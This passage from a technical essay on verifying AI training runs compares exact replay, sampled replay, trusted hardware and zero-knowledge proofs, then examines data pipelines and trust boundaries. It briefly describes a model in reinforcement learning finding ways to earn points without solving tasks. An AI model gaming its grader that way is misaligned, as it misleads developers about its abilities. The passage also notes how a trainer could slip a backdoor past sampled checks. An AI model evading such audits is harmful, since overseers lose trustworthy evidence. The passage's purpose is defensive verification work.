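$$s_n = \big((g_{n,0} + g_{n,1}) + g_{n,2}\big) + \dots + g_{n,7}.$$

Across the six nodes, it adds in pairs:

$$G = \big((s_0 + s_1) + (s_2 + s_3)\big) + (s_4 + s_5).$$

The real calculation also averages at each level. Even averaging needed a rule, because processors divide exactly while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last bit. Open-1B multiplies by the reciprocal everywhere.

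To replay a step from the main phase, an auditor's computer goes through the cluster's work one GPU at a time:

1. It loads the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data stream.
2. It rebuilds the 1,152 windows of the step.
3. For each of the 48 GPUs in turn, it processes six small batches of four windows and adds up their gradients.
4. It combines the 48 results in the order given above.
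5. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

In step 4 it keeps a few running totals, so it never has to hold 48 full gradients at once.

### What a matching hash proves

During the run, each GPU hashed its share of the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. An auditor who reruns a step and gets the same hash knows that the declared data and code, applied to the declared starting state, produce exactly the published result. She doesn't have to trust Gensyn's cluster, staff or logs. If auditors match every step from the initial weights to the final ones, the run included no undeclared update, assuming nobody can break the hash function. An auditor who reran step 700,000 would detect the attack because the declared shard would produce different weights.

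At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one node, a single H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes to check a step in the main phase and about 2.4 years to check the whole run. They therefore propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the 80,957 steps. If that many volunteers each checked one step chosen at random, they would still miss about 37% of the steps, so someone has to assign the work. The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and an auditor who wants to check a step in between presumably has to recompute the steps between the previous checkpoint and that one. Anyone who relies on other people's audits has to trust those auditors instead of Gensyn.

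A replay can also match the original run perfectly and repeat its mistakes. During development, the team found that the 8-bit version of their attention routine was producing zero gradients for one group of weights. A replay with the same routine would have reproduced those zeros. This matters because RepOps is, as Donaghy and colleagues describe it, "a proprietary library", so an auditor who uses it relies on Gensyn's arithmetic to check Gensyn's run. An independent checker would have to reproduce all of its rounding rules. The audit also covers only pretraining, so it provides no evidence of how replay would work for post-training.

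### What reproducible training costs

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimised version of the same model in PyTorch, the standard training software. They ran the tests in bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in training, and int8, an 8-bit integer format.

| Version | Tokens per second, one node | Slowdown | Tokens per second, six nodes | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
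| PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | – | 1,136,000 | – |
| Reproducible, bf16 | 23,600 | 12.2× | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| Reproducible, int8 | 42,100 | 6.8× | 217,500 | 5.2× |
| Reproducible, int8, hashing every step | 40,000 | 7.2× | 169,400 | 6.7× |

The last row shows the setup Gensyn used to train the released model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of actual training. At the speed of the PyTorch version, it would have taken about four days. The slowdown is smaller on six nodes mainly because the slow network between the nodes slowed PyTorch more. On a cluster with a faster network, the slowdown would probably stay closer to the one-node result.

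Hashing takes about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the step time on six nodes, because the system first copies the data from the GPUs to the host machine. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPUs instead, and they expect this to remove nearly all of the hashing overhead. The rest of the slowdown comes mostly from the reproducible operations themselves. On one node, the reproducible bf16 version used 3.3% of the GPUs' theoretical capacity, compared with 40.5% for PyTorch.

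Making training reproducible also lowered the model's quality indirectly. The team chose int8 because reproducible bf16 was about 1.6 times slower, and after 400 billion tokens the int8 model's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the PyTorch version's. This means the int8 model gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower, as a geometric average. The slow training also limited how much data the team could use. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as many tokens and averages 31.9 on the paper's set of benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

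### Checking only part of the run

RepOps comes from an earlier project, *Verde* (2025), which used it to settle disputes between servers. Several servers run the same training program and hash their checkpoints. If the hashes differ, the servers recompute short segments to find where they diverged. The method takes at least twice as much computation as training once, since two servers do the work, and less than ten times as much with RepOps. It is designed for customers who buy training from strangers, but a developer training its own model would have to pay an outsider for a second run.

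Other methods replay only a sample of the steps. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's own machine records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update, and about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, are replayed. The machine computes the fingerprint by projecting each weight matrix onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. Editing the weights between updates changes the fingerprint unless the edit alters a great many weights in a very particular way. With a model of 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

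Those figures are impressive, but the verifier has to trust the program that signs the fingerprints. That program runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscating (scrambling) its code. They assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. A determined trainer with full control of the machine might well manage one of these.

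Replaying a sample of updates, like checking a sample of shards, will probably miss an attacker who tampers rarely. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a single altered update goes unchecked 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the levels of poisoning that earlier research found effective, when the poison is spread evenly over the run. But a single large batch could hold a few hundred poisoned documents, though it is unclear whether their effect would survive the rest of the training.

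Tolerance-based methods avoid special arithmetic by accepting small differences. They go back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021: the trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier recomputes the steps between some of them. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use a version of this in which the verifier picks segments of 50 steps at random. Let $w$ be the weights at the start of a segment, $w'$ the weights the trainer recorded at the end, and $\hat{w}$ the verifier's own result. The relative error is

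$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert},$$

and the segment passes if $e$ stays below a tolerance $\delta$. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model and sees how much its own reruns vary.

For an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the recorded weights could differ from the recomputed ones by 84% of the distance the weights moved in that segment and still pass. If a trainer fabricates a share $s$ of the run, the chance that $k$ sampled segments all pass is at most about $(1-s)^k$. With ten segments, this limit is about 35% if the trainer fabricated a tenth of the run and 0.1% if they fabricated half. A trainer who tampers with a single segment, say to plant a backdoor, is caught only 1.5–12% of the time.

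Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining, mostly because of the reference model, although checking a further submission took under 1.5 seconds plus a quick statistical test. These models are thousands of times smaller than Open-1B, so the figures are weak evidence about language models. The weakness of a loose tolerance is more likely to apply to them. *OVIG* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit permissive distance limits, especially over long segments. Its method compares gradients instead and allows for the differences between machines that arise in honest runs.

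*ReplayAudit* (2026) covers outsourced fine-tuning and uses sealed measurements from each step to choose which intervals to replay. A good training log is useful to both sides of this debate, because a verifier must know what went into a step before replaying it.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware lets a verifier check which program ran without running it again. Atlas, the prototype from Intel Labs, uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypts and isolates a virtual machine so that the administrator of the physical computer cannot read or alter its memory. At launch, the processor computes digests of the software it loads into the virtual machine and signs the result. A verifier can trace the signature back to a key from the manufacturer.

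In Spoczynski and colleagues' design, the helper program that hashes each stage's files also monitors changes to weights and settings. When the stage ends, the program signs a record with a key generated inside the protected environment. The research team and the cloud provider's staff cannot use that key, so they cannot write the record themselves. A verifier checks the signature and digests against a list of known good values, then the environment's measurement, and then the history of the inputs. The design assumes that the cloud provider or model producer may be malicious, but that the operators of the public log are honest. It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

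The overhead of under 8% covers both Atlas case studies, and there is no separate figure for the rerankers. The BERT test started with a pretrained version and continued through deployment. The rerankers were based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B and ran on Intel Xeon processors. Caching earlier results cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several protected machines to future work, and they expect confidential GPUs to fill the gap in GPU attestation.

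A measurement of code also leaves a good deal open:

- It identifies the program but does not show that the program is free of backdoors. Someone still has to review the source code and rebuild it to get the expected digest.
- It covers what the machine loaded at launch. Data, settings and commands that arrive later appear in the evidence only if the measured program hashes and records them.
- An operator who can sideload data through a normal function of the training program doesn't need to change the code, so the measurement stays valid.

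Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that trusted hardware alone cannot establish which data a trainer used or whether the updates followed the stated policy.

The hardware can make the training log more credible than an ordinary log, even if the training isn't reproducible. In the attack at the start of this section, the attacker replaced or modified the training job, which would change its measurement. If the attacker instead used the original program's sideloading function, a well-written program would record that. The verifier then relies on a known program and the hardware's maker for the log entries, and no longer has to trust whoever administers the cluster.

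GPU support has improved since Atlas. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured training on one computer with eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they used the same hardware and disks in both cases and changed only the protection.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
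|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit floating point | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts is a model that uses only part of its weights for each token. In all three cases, the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic ran at full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

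Training across several computers is harder. Large clusters normally use a direct path between the network card and GPU memory, but the protected mode on this hardware blocks it. Data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends over an encrypted channel instead. On this machine, that channel carried 3.5 GB per second into the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows multi-machine training. A new standard for connecting devices securely should make the indirect route unnecessary, but the hardware and drivers they used do not support it yet.

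Newer hardware can protect more GPUs as a single unit. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA says the protection extends "across the full rack-scale platform", and its product page lists the rack as available now. A developer could probably fine-tune quite large models inside one rack. A run like Olmo 3's, on 1,024 GPUs, would need 15 racks, and the traffic between them would need separate protection.

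### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. A developer could use one to show that the training updates followed the declared rules on data from a committed dataset, without revealing the data. In principle this is the most attractive evidence, because the verifier does not have to repeat the training or trust the developer's hardware, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

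Akgül and colleagues apply the idea to LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Freezing most of the model makes the proof much smaller. For each step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradients are correct to within a stated error, and that the optimizer followed its settings. The system then merges these proofs into one. Proving a step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with sequences of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4–6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to verify. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the training has to use rounded arithmetic and approximate some functions. This raises the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2–3%.

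*VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves fine-tuning one iteration at a time and restricts the trainable matrices to one part of each attention layer. For ordinary training of all weights, Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs slightly under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 100 billion would take nearly three hours per update, before allowing for larger batches. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic, and titled a June 2026 paper *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*. Judging by the published timings, proofs look practical for now for small fine-tuning jobs, and perhaps for a final safety adjustment to a model that someone has checked in another way.

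### The reply from the hybrid side

A defender of the hybrid can accept that replay and proofs give better evidence but still object that developers cannot use them on the runs that matter most. Experiments so far have been small, except those that used trusted hardware.

| Method | Largest training job tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion weights, 48 GPUs | Training 5 to 12 times slower, plus the audits |
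| Sampled replay with a signing program (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights, 2 GPUs | Up to 19% more time |
| Replay with a tolerance (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 11–24% more time per step |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feasibility of methods for checking compliance with AI rules and treaties. It lists proof-of-learning and proof-of-training as still needing research and development.

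The reply is convincing against exact replay because of the time and hardware that replay would need. If reproducible operations slowed the training of Olmo 3's base model by a factor of 5.2, its 47 days would become about eight months on the same GPUs. The real factor could be quite different, because the 5.2 figure comes from a much smaller model and a slow network, and RepOps has had far less tuning than PyTorch. But a company racing to release its next model would struggle to justify even a factor of two. Single-device replay would also need too much memory, since no single GPU could hold the 1.2 TB checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights. An auditor would need a cluster or a much slower method that works from disk.

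Overhead is a much weaker argument against trusted hardware, since an extra 13% would add about six days to those 47. The remaining argument for the hybrid is that trusted hardware hasn't been tested across many machines, and that may change as protected racks come into use. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a single machine already has little reason to settle for an ordinary log.

Mid-run changes are a better argument against making training hermetic than against verifying it, because replay requires an exact record of what happened, not inputs declared in advance. Engineering problems split Open-1B's run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Some steps ran twice as a result, so the team compared the hashes to confirm that each restart had worked. The training program also had a rule to skip five updates whenever the gradient grew too large, which happened twice,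 and an auditor's computer can apply the same rule. An engineer could also lower the learning rate by hand, as long as the log recorded the new value and the step at which it took effect.

Changing the software takes more work when the run must be exactly replayable. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The fix included a change to the model's architecture and a new gradient routine that had to give identical bits on all hardware. A team with an ordinary logged run could patch the routine within hours, but a team that promises exact replay has to make the patch reproducible first. Reproducible training also slows down every failed attempt. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this burden by letting researchers experiment freely and commit only to the run they want verified, though the verifier then learns nothing about how they arrived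 at it.

A developer also has to decide before training starts whether the run should be exactly reproducible. With ordinary operations and an excellent log, the developer can rerun any step approximately, but not bit for bit on other hardware. If a regulator or customer might later ask for an exact replay, the developer has to use reproducible operations from the first step.

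## How much of a modern training effort can be made hermetic

The hybrid design assumes that a developer can finish preparing its data before training starts. In the reference design, the control plane signs the data manifest after the packing job ends, and the training job only reads the data. At least one large developer pretrains in much the same way. Later stages rely more on model-generated text. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates this text, so there is no finished dataset to sign beforehand.

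The answer also depends on what a verifier wants from each step. *Rebuilding* a step means that someone else runs the same program on the same inputs and gets the same bytes. *Freezing* its output means that the developer hashes the bytes and signs the manifest, so that any later change can be detected. A verifier who receives a frozen file of tokens can confirm that it is the file the developer signed, but she has to trust the developer that the tokens came from the declared documents unless she can rebuild the file. Even a hermetic step can fail to rebuild exactly, as many Nix packages did.

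### Which data steps an outsider can rebuild

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail the data preparation for Beam, a mixture-of-experts language model with 501 billion weights. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

| Step | In Beam | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting web pages | 245 billion HTML pages from commercial crawls and Common Crawl, a public web archive | Check a frozen copy |
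| Removing duplicates, filtering by rules | Text hashes, limits on document and word length | Rebuild |
| Filtering by classifier | Learned quality scores for each document | Rebuild approximately |
| Reading PDFs | A model that turns page images into text | Check a frozen copy |
| Writing new text with models | Most of the data for midtraining, the phase after pretraining | Check a frozen copy |
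| Tokenization and packing | About 1.45 billion sequences of 16,384 tokens | Rebuild |

"Rebuild" assumes that the outsider has the inputs and the software. For Beam, that would include licensed data and a proprietary HTML parser.

Nobody can repeat a web crawl, because the pages change. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a data supplier can change its cleaning or deduplication without telling anyone, so the developer has to record the state of each source when acquiring the data. A verifier can compare the developer's snapshot of a public archive with the archive's own copy, but for a commercial crawl the verifier has to rely on both the supplier and the developer.

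Tokenization and packing are much easier to repeat because they work with text and whole numbers. Random sampling can be repeatable too. When Reflection used only part of a source, it selected documents based on the source, a seed, the epoch (which pass through the data it was on) and the target share. The same settings therefore pick the same documents regardless of the number of machines.

### Filters that depend on a neural network

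Classifier filters fall between these cases. Beam's English web data came to 19.5 trillion tokens after rule-based filtering, and classifiers then removed about half, leaving 9.7 trillion. A developer can pin a classifier's weights, but its scores can still differ in the last digits from one GPU to another.

Let $s_i$ be the score of document $i$, $\tau$ the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference that rounding can make. Only documents with

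$$|s_i - \tau| \le \varepsilon$$

can end up on different sides of the threshold in two honest runs. If a billion documents have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, about 2,000 of them are that close.

Losing 2,000 documents out of a billion would hardly affect the model, but it would change the digests. Packing joins documents end to end, so a single missing document shifts the text in every window after it. The verifier's rebuild would then differ from the original almost everywhere.

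A developer can avoid most of this by splitting the stage into two jobs. The first computes the scores and saves them in a fixed file. The second compares the saved scores with the threshold, and anyone can reproduce its output exactly. The verifier recomputes a sample of the scores and accepts tiny differences. Anyone sneaking in a bad document would have to give it a clearly false score, which recomputing that document's score would reveal.

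Another option is a simpler classifier such as fastText, which runs on ordinary CPUs and is probably easier to repeat exactly than a larger network on GPUs. Reflection trained both a fastText classifier and an in-house one on the same labels. Given a page worth keeping and one worth dropping, fastText ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the in-house classifier 95%. A developer who chose fastText to make verification easier would therefore get somewhat worse data.

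Reflection trained the classifier on labels that a language model assigned to several hundred thousand documents. A verifier who rebuilds the filtering still takes those labels as given.

PDF processing is harder to make hermetic. Reflection's text-recognition model ran on several types of GPU, with settings tuned for each, and processed pages from many documents together. The pipeline skipped a page after three failed retries and dropped any document with more than two such pages, so a temporary hardware fault could, in principle, remove a document from the corpus. The practical option is to freeze the recognised text along with the original PDFs, so that a verifier can check a sample of the text against the PDFs by eye or with another program.

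### Text that models write

Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A rounding difference that changes one token can therefore change everything that follows. This can happen even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable token.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one common cause of diverging outputs. A server processes several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The calculation may be deterministic for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which other requests share it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect with one fixed prompt and a model with 8 billion weights. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output differed from the single-prompt output from token 58 onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 matched the single-prompt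 output. This single example doesn't show how often outputs diverge.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bf16, reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem, within about the first 100 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

Developers also often want randomness. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each real document as an English Wikipedia article at temperature 1. This means it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, which gives several different versions of the same document. A recorded seed fixes the random draws, but the probabilities can still shift slightly with the hardware.

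Synthetic text is no longer a minor part of training data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of it, about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web documents. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A verifier could easily inspect those articles but would learn little from them about what the generating models added or got wrong.

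Rebuilding this text would also take a lot of computing power. A model needs roughly 2 arithmetic operations per active weight to process a token, and about 6 to train on one. Regenerating 8 trillion tokens would therefore take about as much arithmetic as training a model of the generator's size on 2.7 trillion tokens. The argument that outer stages take little computing power to check does not apply to this stage.

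Exact repetition is becoming more feasible, though. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, software that fixes the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. The results were identical to the bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU in all seven test cases. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the previous best method, a method that only makes differences rare. It leaves attention and several smaller operations to the ordinary software, so it does not yet guarantee identical text.

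In the same experiments, one model's prompt template inserted the current date as an undeclared input, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts on different GPUs. This alone made up to 37.6% of prompts diverge when they would otherwise have matched. A hermetic text-generation job therefore has to fix the clock as well as the model, prompts, source documents and seed.

None of this helps if another company owns the generator and runs it behind an online interface, because the provider can replace the model without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users could not select the earlier version. A developer who buys text from such a service can only keep a fixed copy of the text.

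Reflection used many open models to write, check and repair examples for Beam's midtraining. It also measured how often a checkpoint of its own model solved certain problems, and used the results to select problems of suitable difficulty. This selection depends on an earlier stage of training. A hermetic job can still perform it if the job declares the checkpoint as an input, but data preparation and training then alternate.

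### Compiling the data before training

Pretraining suits the hybrid approach best. Before Beam's run, a separate data job combined the chosen documents into fixed sequences and stored them in exact training order, so the training loop did no sampling, mixing, shuffling or packing. Each span of tokens had a record of its source document.

Compiling the data before training takes many decisions out of the logged core. Beam's training went through its code data 2.3 times on average but used only about 70% of its multilingual web data. If the training loop had made these choices, a verifier would have had to reconstruct them from its log. With compiled data, she can count the tokens from each source directly. Before training began, another of Reflection's jobs checked the data's sources, proportions, token counts and shuffle quality. An outside auditor with access to the files could run the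 same checks.

At 4 bytes per token, the compiled data would take about 95 TB but would be easy to hash. The loader on the training cluster still has to divide sequences among GPUs and resume from the right position after a crash. Beam's pretraining job recovered from 103 interruptions in 22 days, each time continuing from a recorded position in the same fixed order.

The frozen order shows what the training job should have read, but not what it actually read. An attacker who gets access to the stored files before anyone hashes them can also change the frozen version.

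### Replacing the unread data

Developers sometimes get better data after a long run has started. Reflection handles this with *tail-patching*, which keeps everything the model has already read and compiles a new version of the remaining data. Sources the patch doesn't change continue from where they were. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the new part is bit-for-bit identical to what the model would have read if the run had been planned to use the new mixture from that point.

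Reflection relaunched Beam's pretraining for the last 20% of the steps and calls this relaunch the tailpatch. At about 50 million tokens per step, that part of the run covered some 4.8 trillion tokens. The relaunch also included software fixes that had accumulated during the run. A single relaunch can therefore change both the data and the code.

Take the reference design again, with 10,000 shards and 100 steps per shard. Suppose the developer replaces the remaining data after step 800,000. Let $d_1, \dots, d_{10000}$ be the shard digests in the old manifest and $d'_1, d'_2, \dots$ those in the new one. The first thing to check is that the patch left the past alone:

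$$d_i = d'_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 8000.$$

A verifier would also need the following:

- The attestation for the new packing job, with the new mixture and a manifest for every added source.
- The position in each source at step 800,000. She can work this out from the old data if its token spans carry source records, and then confirm that unchanged sources continued correctly.
- The log entry for the switch, as for any manual change, with the step and the checkpoint from which the run continued.
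- The digests of the old and new training code, if the code changed.

She needs this set for every patch, because one manifest no longer describes the whole run. If the job crashes at step 803,000 and restarts from the step 790,000 checkpoint, it must read the old data again until step 800,000, then switch to the new data.

A tail-patch fits the rule that a hermetic stage declares its inputs in advance, because the packing job for the new data can declare them. But the decision to patch may follow from an evaluation of the half-trained model or a drop in its performance, and only the log can record the reason.

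### Preparing data while the model trains

Many developers have the data loader tokenize, mix and pack their data during training instead of compiling it beforehand. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) explains that teams often change their filters and mixtures, and that recompiling a petabyte-scale corpus after every change is prohibitively expensive. Compiling video isn't viable at all, because decoded frames take up far more space than the compressed files.

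In an ordinary loader, the order of the data depends on the number of GPUs and worker processes. Zephon, an open-source loader, removes that dependence by dividing the data into a fixed number of *lanes*, each with its own order and packing state. In each lane, one thread makes all the ordering decisions while other workers do the heavy processing in parallel. The loader numbers the workers' results so that it can put them back in sequence.

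With $L$ lanes and $N$ packed samples per training step, every lane contributes $N/L$ samples to each step. The batch for step $t$ is

$$B_t = \langle b_{0,t}, b_{1,t}, \dots, b_{L-1,t} \rangle,$$

where $b_{\ell,t}$ is the share from lane $\ell$. With four lanes, two GPUs can take two lanes each, or four GPUs can take one each, and the batch stays the same. Böther and colleagues confirmed this by comparing hashes of the batches on 8 to 64 GPUs. The ordering and recovery guarantees reduced the loader's peak speed by 16% for text and 22% for documents with images. This slows training only if the loader becomes the bottleneck.

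Online loading is therefore compatible with rebuilding, as Open-1B's seeded data stream also suggests. A verifier could run the loader by itself on ordinary CPUs, hash every batch and compare the hashes with those in the training log. But several conditions have to hold:

- The developer must pin the raw files. Zephon's current mixtures refer to datasets by storage path, not by digest.
- The log must record any change to the mixture. Zephon allows new weights between chunks of data, and if those weights depend on the model's progress, the loader alone cannot reproduce them.
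- Custom processing steps must be deterministic. Zephon includes a test that flags those that aren't, but it can't enforce the rule.

Even then, the loader runs on the training machines as part of the tenant's job, so the control plane of a separate build platform cannot attest to it. Nobody can inspect the finished data before the expensive run begins, either. For text, a sensible compromise is to load data online during experiments and compile it for the final run. For video, a pinned, deterministic loader may be the best available option.

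### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. For an agent that writes software, a rollout includes the model's reasoning, its commands and their output. These rollouts are the training data, and the training run generates them as it proceeds, so no earlier stage can prepare them.

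For Beam, reinforcement learning took roughly twice as many GPU-days as pretraining, if the full cluster was busy throughout. Reflection's main reinforcement-learning campaign used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, while pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for about 22 days. About 80% of the reinforcement-learning GPUs generated rollouts and the rest updated the weights. The main campaign, trial runs and a final distillation phase together produced over 100 million rollouts. Even if a developer compiled its pretraining set perfectly, the data for most of its training compute could therefore still be generated inside the logged core.

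Much of what surrounds the rollouts can be pinned. The table uses Beam's arrangements as an example.

| The developer can pin in advance | The log has to record |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and training code | Every rollout used, with the model version behind each token |
| Tasks and the container images they run in | Which tasks entered each batch, and changes to the task mix |
| Test scripts, the judge model's weights, the initial grading criteria | Scores, and each revision of the criteria |
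| Snapshots of software packages | Requests to outside websites and what came back |

Task environments are good candidates for hermetic treatment because a developer can build and test every one before the run. Reflection selected nearly a million tasks from a pool of several million. It identified the images for its office-work tasks by digest, and its sandboxes could fetch software packages from internal mirrors or chosen snapshots. For terminal tasks, a reference solution had to earn full marks in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero every time.

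The contents of the pinned set still changed. Reflection altered the task mix five times and updated the judge's criteria when the model found new ways to earn points without solving the task. Freezing the criteria for four weeks would have rewarded the model for cheating. Each revision can be a signed file with its own digest, but the log should record when it was applied.

The run included web-search tasks only near its end, and these used the live internet through an outside search provider. A developer could replace the live internet with a frozen copy of the web, though this would make the task less realistic. Otherwise, it has to save the pages the model saw.

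The rollouts themselves cannot practically be rebuilt exactly, because tokens come from random sampling and the system keeps changing the model while rollouts are being generated. Half of Beam's rollouts took longer than about 12 minutes, and one training step in five used at least one that had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest would have left thousands of GPUs idle, so the system sent new weights to the machines mid-rollout, and the beginning and end of one answer could come from different versions of the model. The system also discarded rollouts that missed a deadline, so a machine's speed could affect what the model learned. After a serious crash, it went back to a checkpoint and generated new rollouts without trying to reproduce the lost ones.

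A developer can still freeze the rollouts after generating them, by saving and hashing each batch before the model trains on it. For a programming task, a verifier can then run the pinned tests on the saved solution and check the score. A judge model's score is less certain, because it comes from another round of GPU inference.

The record would be large. For each token, Beam's trainer reuses the model's choice of 8 experts out of 256 in each of 49 layers, so these choices are inputs to the training step. At one byte per choice, they take up 392 bytes per token, about a hundred times as much as the token itself. If 80 million rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens each, the expert choices alone would take up 1.6 petabytes.

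With the right checkpoint, a verifier could also test whether the model plausibly wrote a saved rollout, by running the model over the text and comparing each token's probability with the recorded one. In Beam's run, the log probabilities differed by only 0.0085 on average between the machines that generated the text and those that trained on it. Text that an attacker wrote and inserted would probably stand out. The test would not catch an attacker who changed the scores, or who kept only the genuine rollouts that showed a behaviour they wanted to reinforce.

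## Where the trust boundary falls

Suppose a verifier checks the reference design and finds that all four attestations have valid signatures, every digest matches, and evaluation report 19ab traces back to data manifest 7c1e without a gap. Whether she can conclude that model 4dd9 came from that data depends on the *trust boundary*, the line around the people and systems she has to trust.

### What valid signatures establish

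A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed a statement. To check whether the statement is true, the verifier has to repeat the work, which is possible only for some stages.

| Attestation | Signed statement | What a matching rebuild adds |
|---|---|---|
| A1, packing | Packer 91fa turned tokens 5b20 into manifest 7c1e | Proof that these tokens give exactly these shards |
| A2, training | A run on manifest 7c1e produced checkpoint a613 | Not available, because an honest rerun gives different weights |
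| A3, conversion | Converter 08e7 turned checkpoint a613 into model 4dd9 | Proof that this checkpoint gives exactly this model |
| A4, evaluation | Model 4dd9 got the scores in report 19ab | Confirmation of the scores, apart from rounding differences between GPUs |

The model came from tokens 5b20 only if A1, A2 and A3 are all true. If $p_k$ is the probability that attestation $A_k$ is true, then

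$$P(A_1, A_2 \text{ and } A_3 \text{ are true}) \le \min(p_1, p_2, p_3).$$

If the verifier gives A2 a 95% chance of being true and the other two 99% each, and the three are independent, the probability that the whole chain holds is about 93%. Rebuilding the packed data and the model raises that to 95%, and further work on the outer stages can't raise it higher. The claim that this model came from this data therefore still depends on the training log.

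Most outsiders can't do the rebuilding either, because they don't have the training data. SLSA describes the same problem for closed-source software. The owner has to give several independent parties access to the source, which is often unacceptable, or pay for several independent rebuilders of its own. Rebuilders that all run the same pipeline software aren't truly independent, because one flaw in it can let an attacker compromise them all.

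A lab could instead let an auditor see the evidence and sign a short summary of the result, which SLSA calls a verification summary attestation. The public would then have to trust the auditor as well as the people the auditor relied on.

### Who writes the log

The training platform signs A2, but it may have observed very little of what the log describes. SLSA has a rule for a similar case, in which a customer connects its own machines to a hosted build service. The security requirements apply to whichever systems supply the information in the provenance. The hosted service's security is therefore irrelevant if the customer's machine writes the provenance, but if both contribute, both must meet the requirements.

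Many training logs come from the training script, which is part of the tenant's job. Anyone who can change the script or the memory of the running process can control what is logged, so the trust boundary includes the whole training team and every software package the script loads. If the platform signs the finished log, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since the platform signed it.

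The storage layer is harder for the team to manipulate, and it can record which files the job opened and when. The log harvesting that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe relies on these records. The verifier then has to trust the storage administrators instead of the team. But a record that the job opened shard 7,000 doesn't prove that the job trained on it, because the job could have read the shard and ignored it.

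A separate control plane starts the job, so it can record the container image, settings and machines. It can also be the only route for changing a running job. This puts the training team outside the trust boundary for log entries about the job's setup and any changes to it, but the control plane still can't observe what happens within a training step.

A good log would therefore have several authors:

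| Entry | Best author | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, container image and settings at the start | Control plane | Platform administrators |
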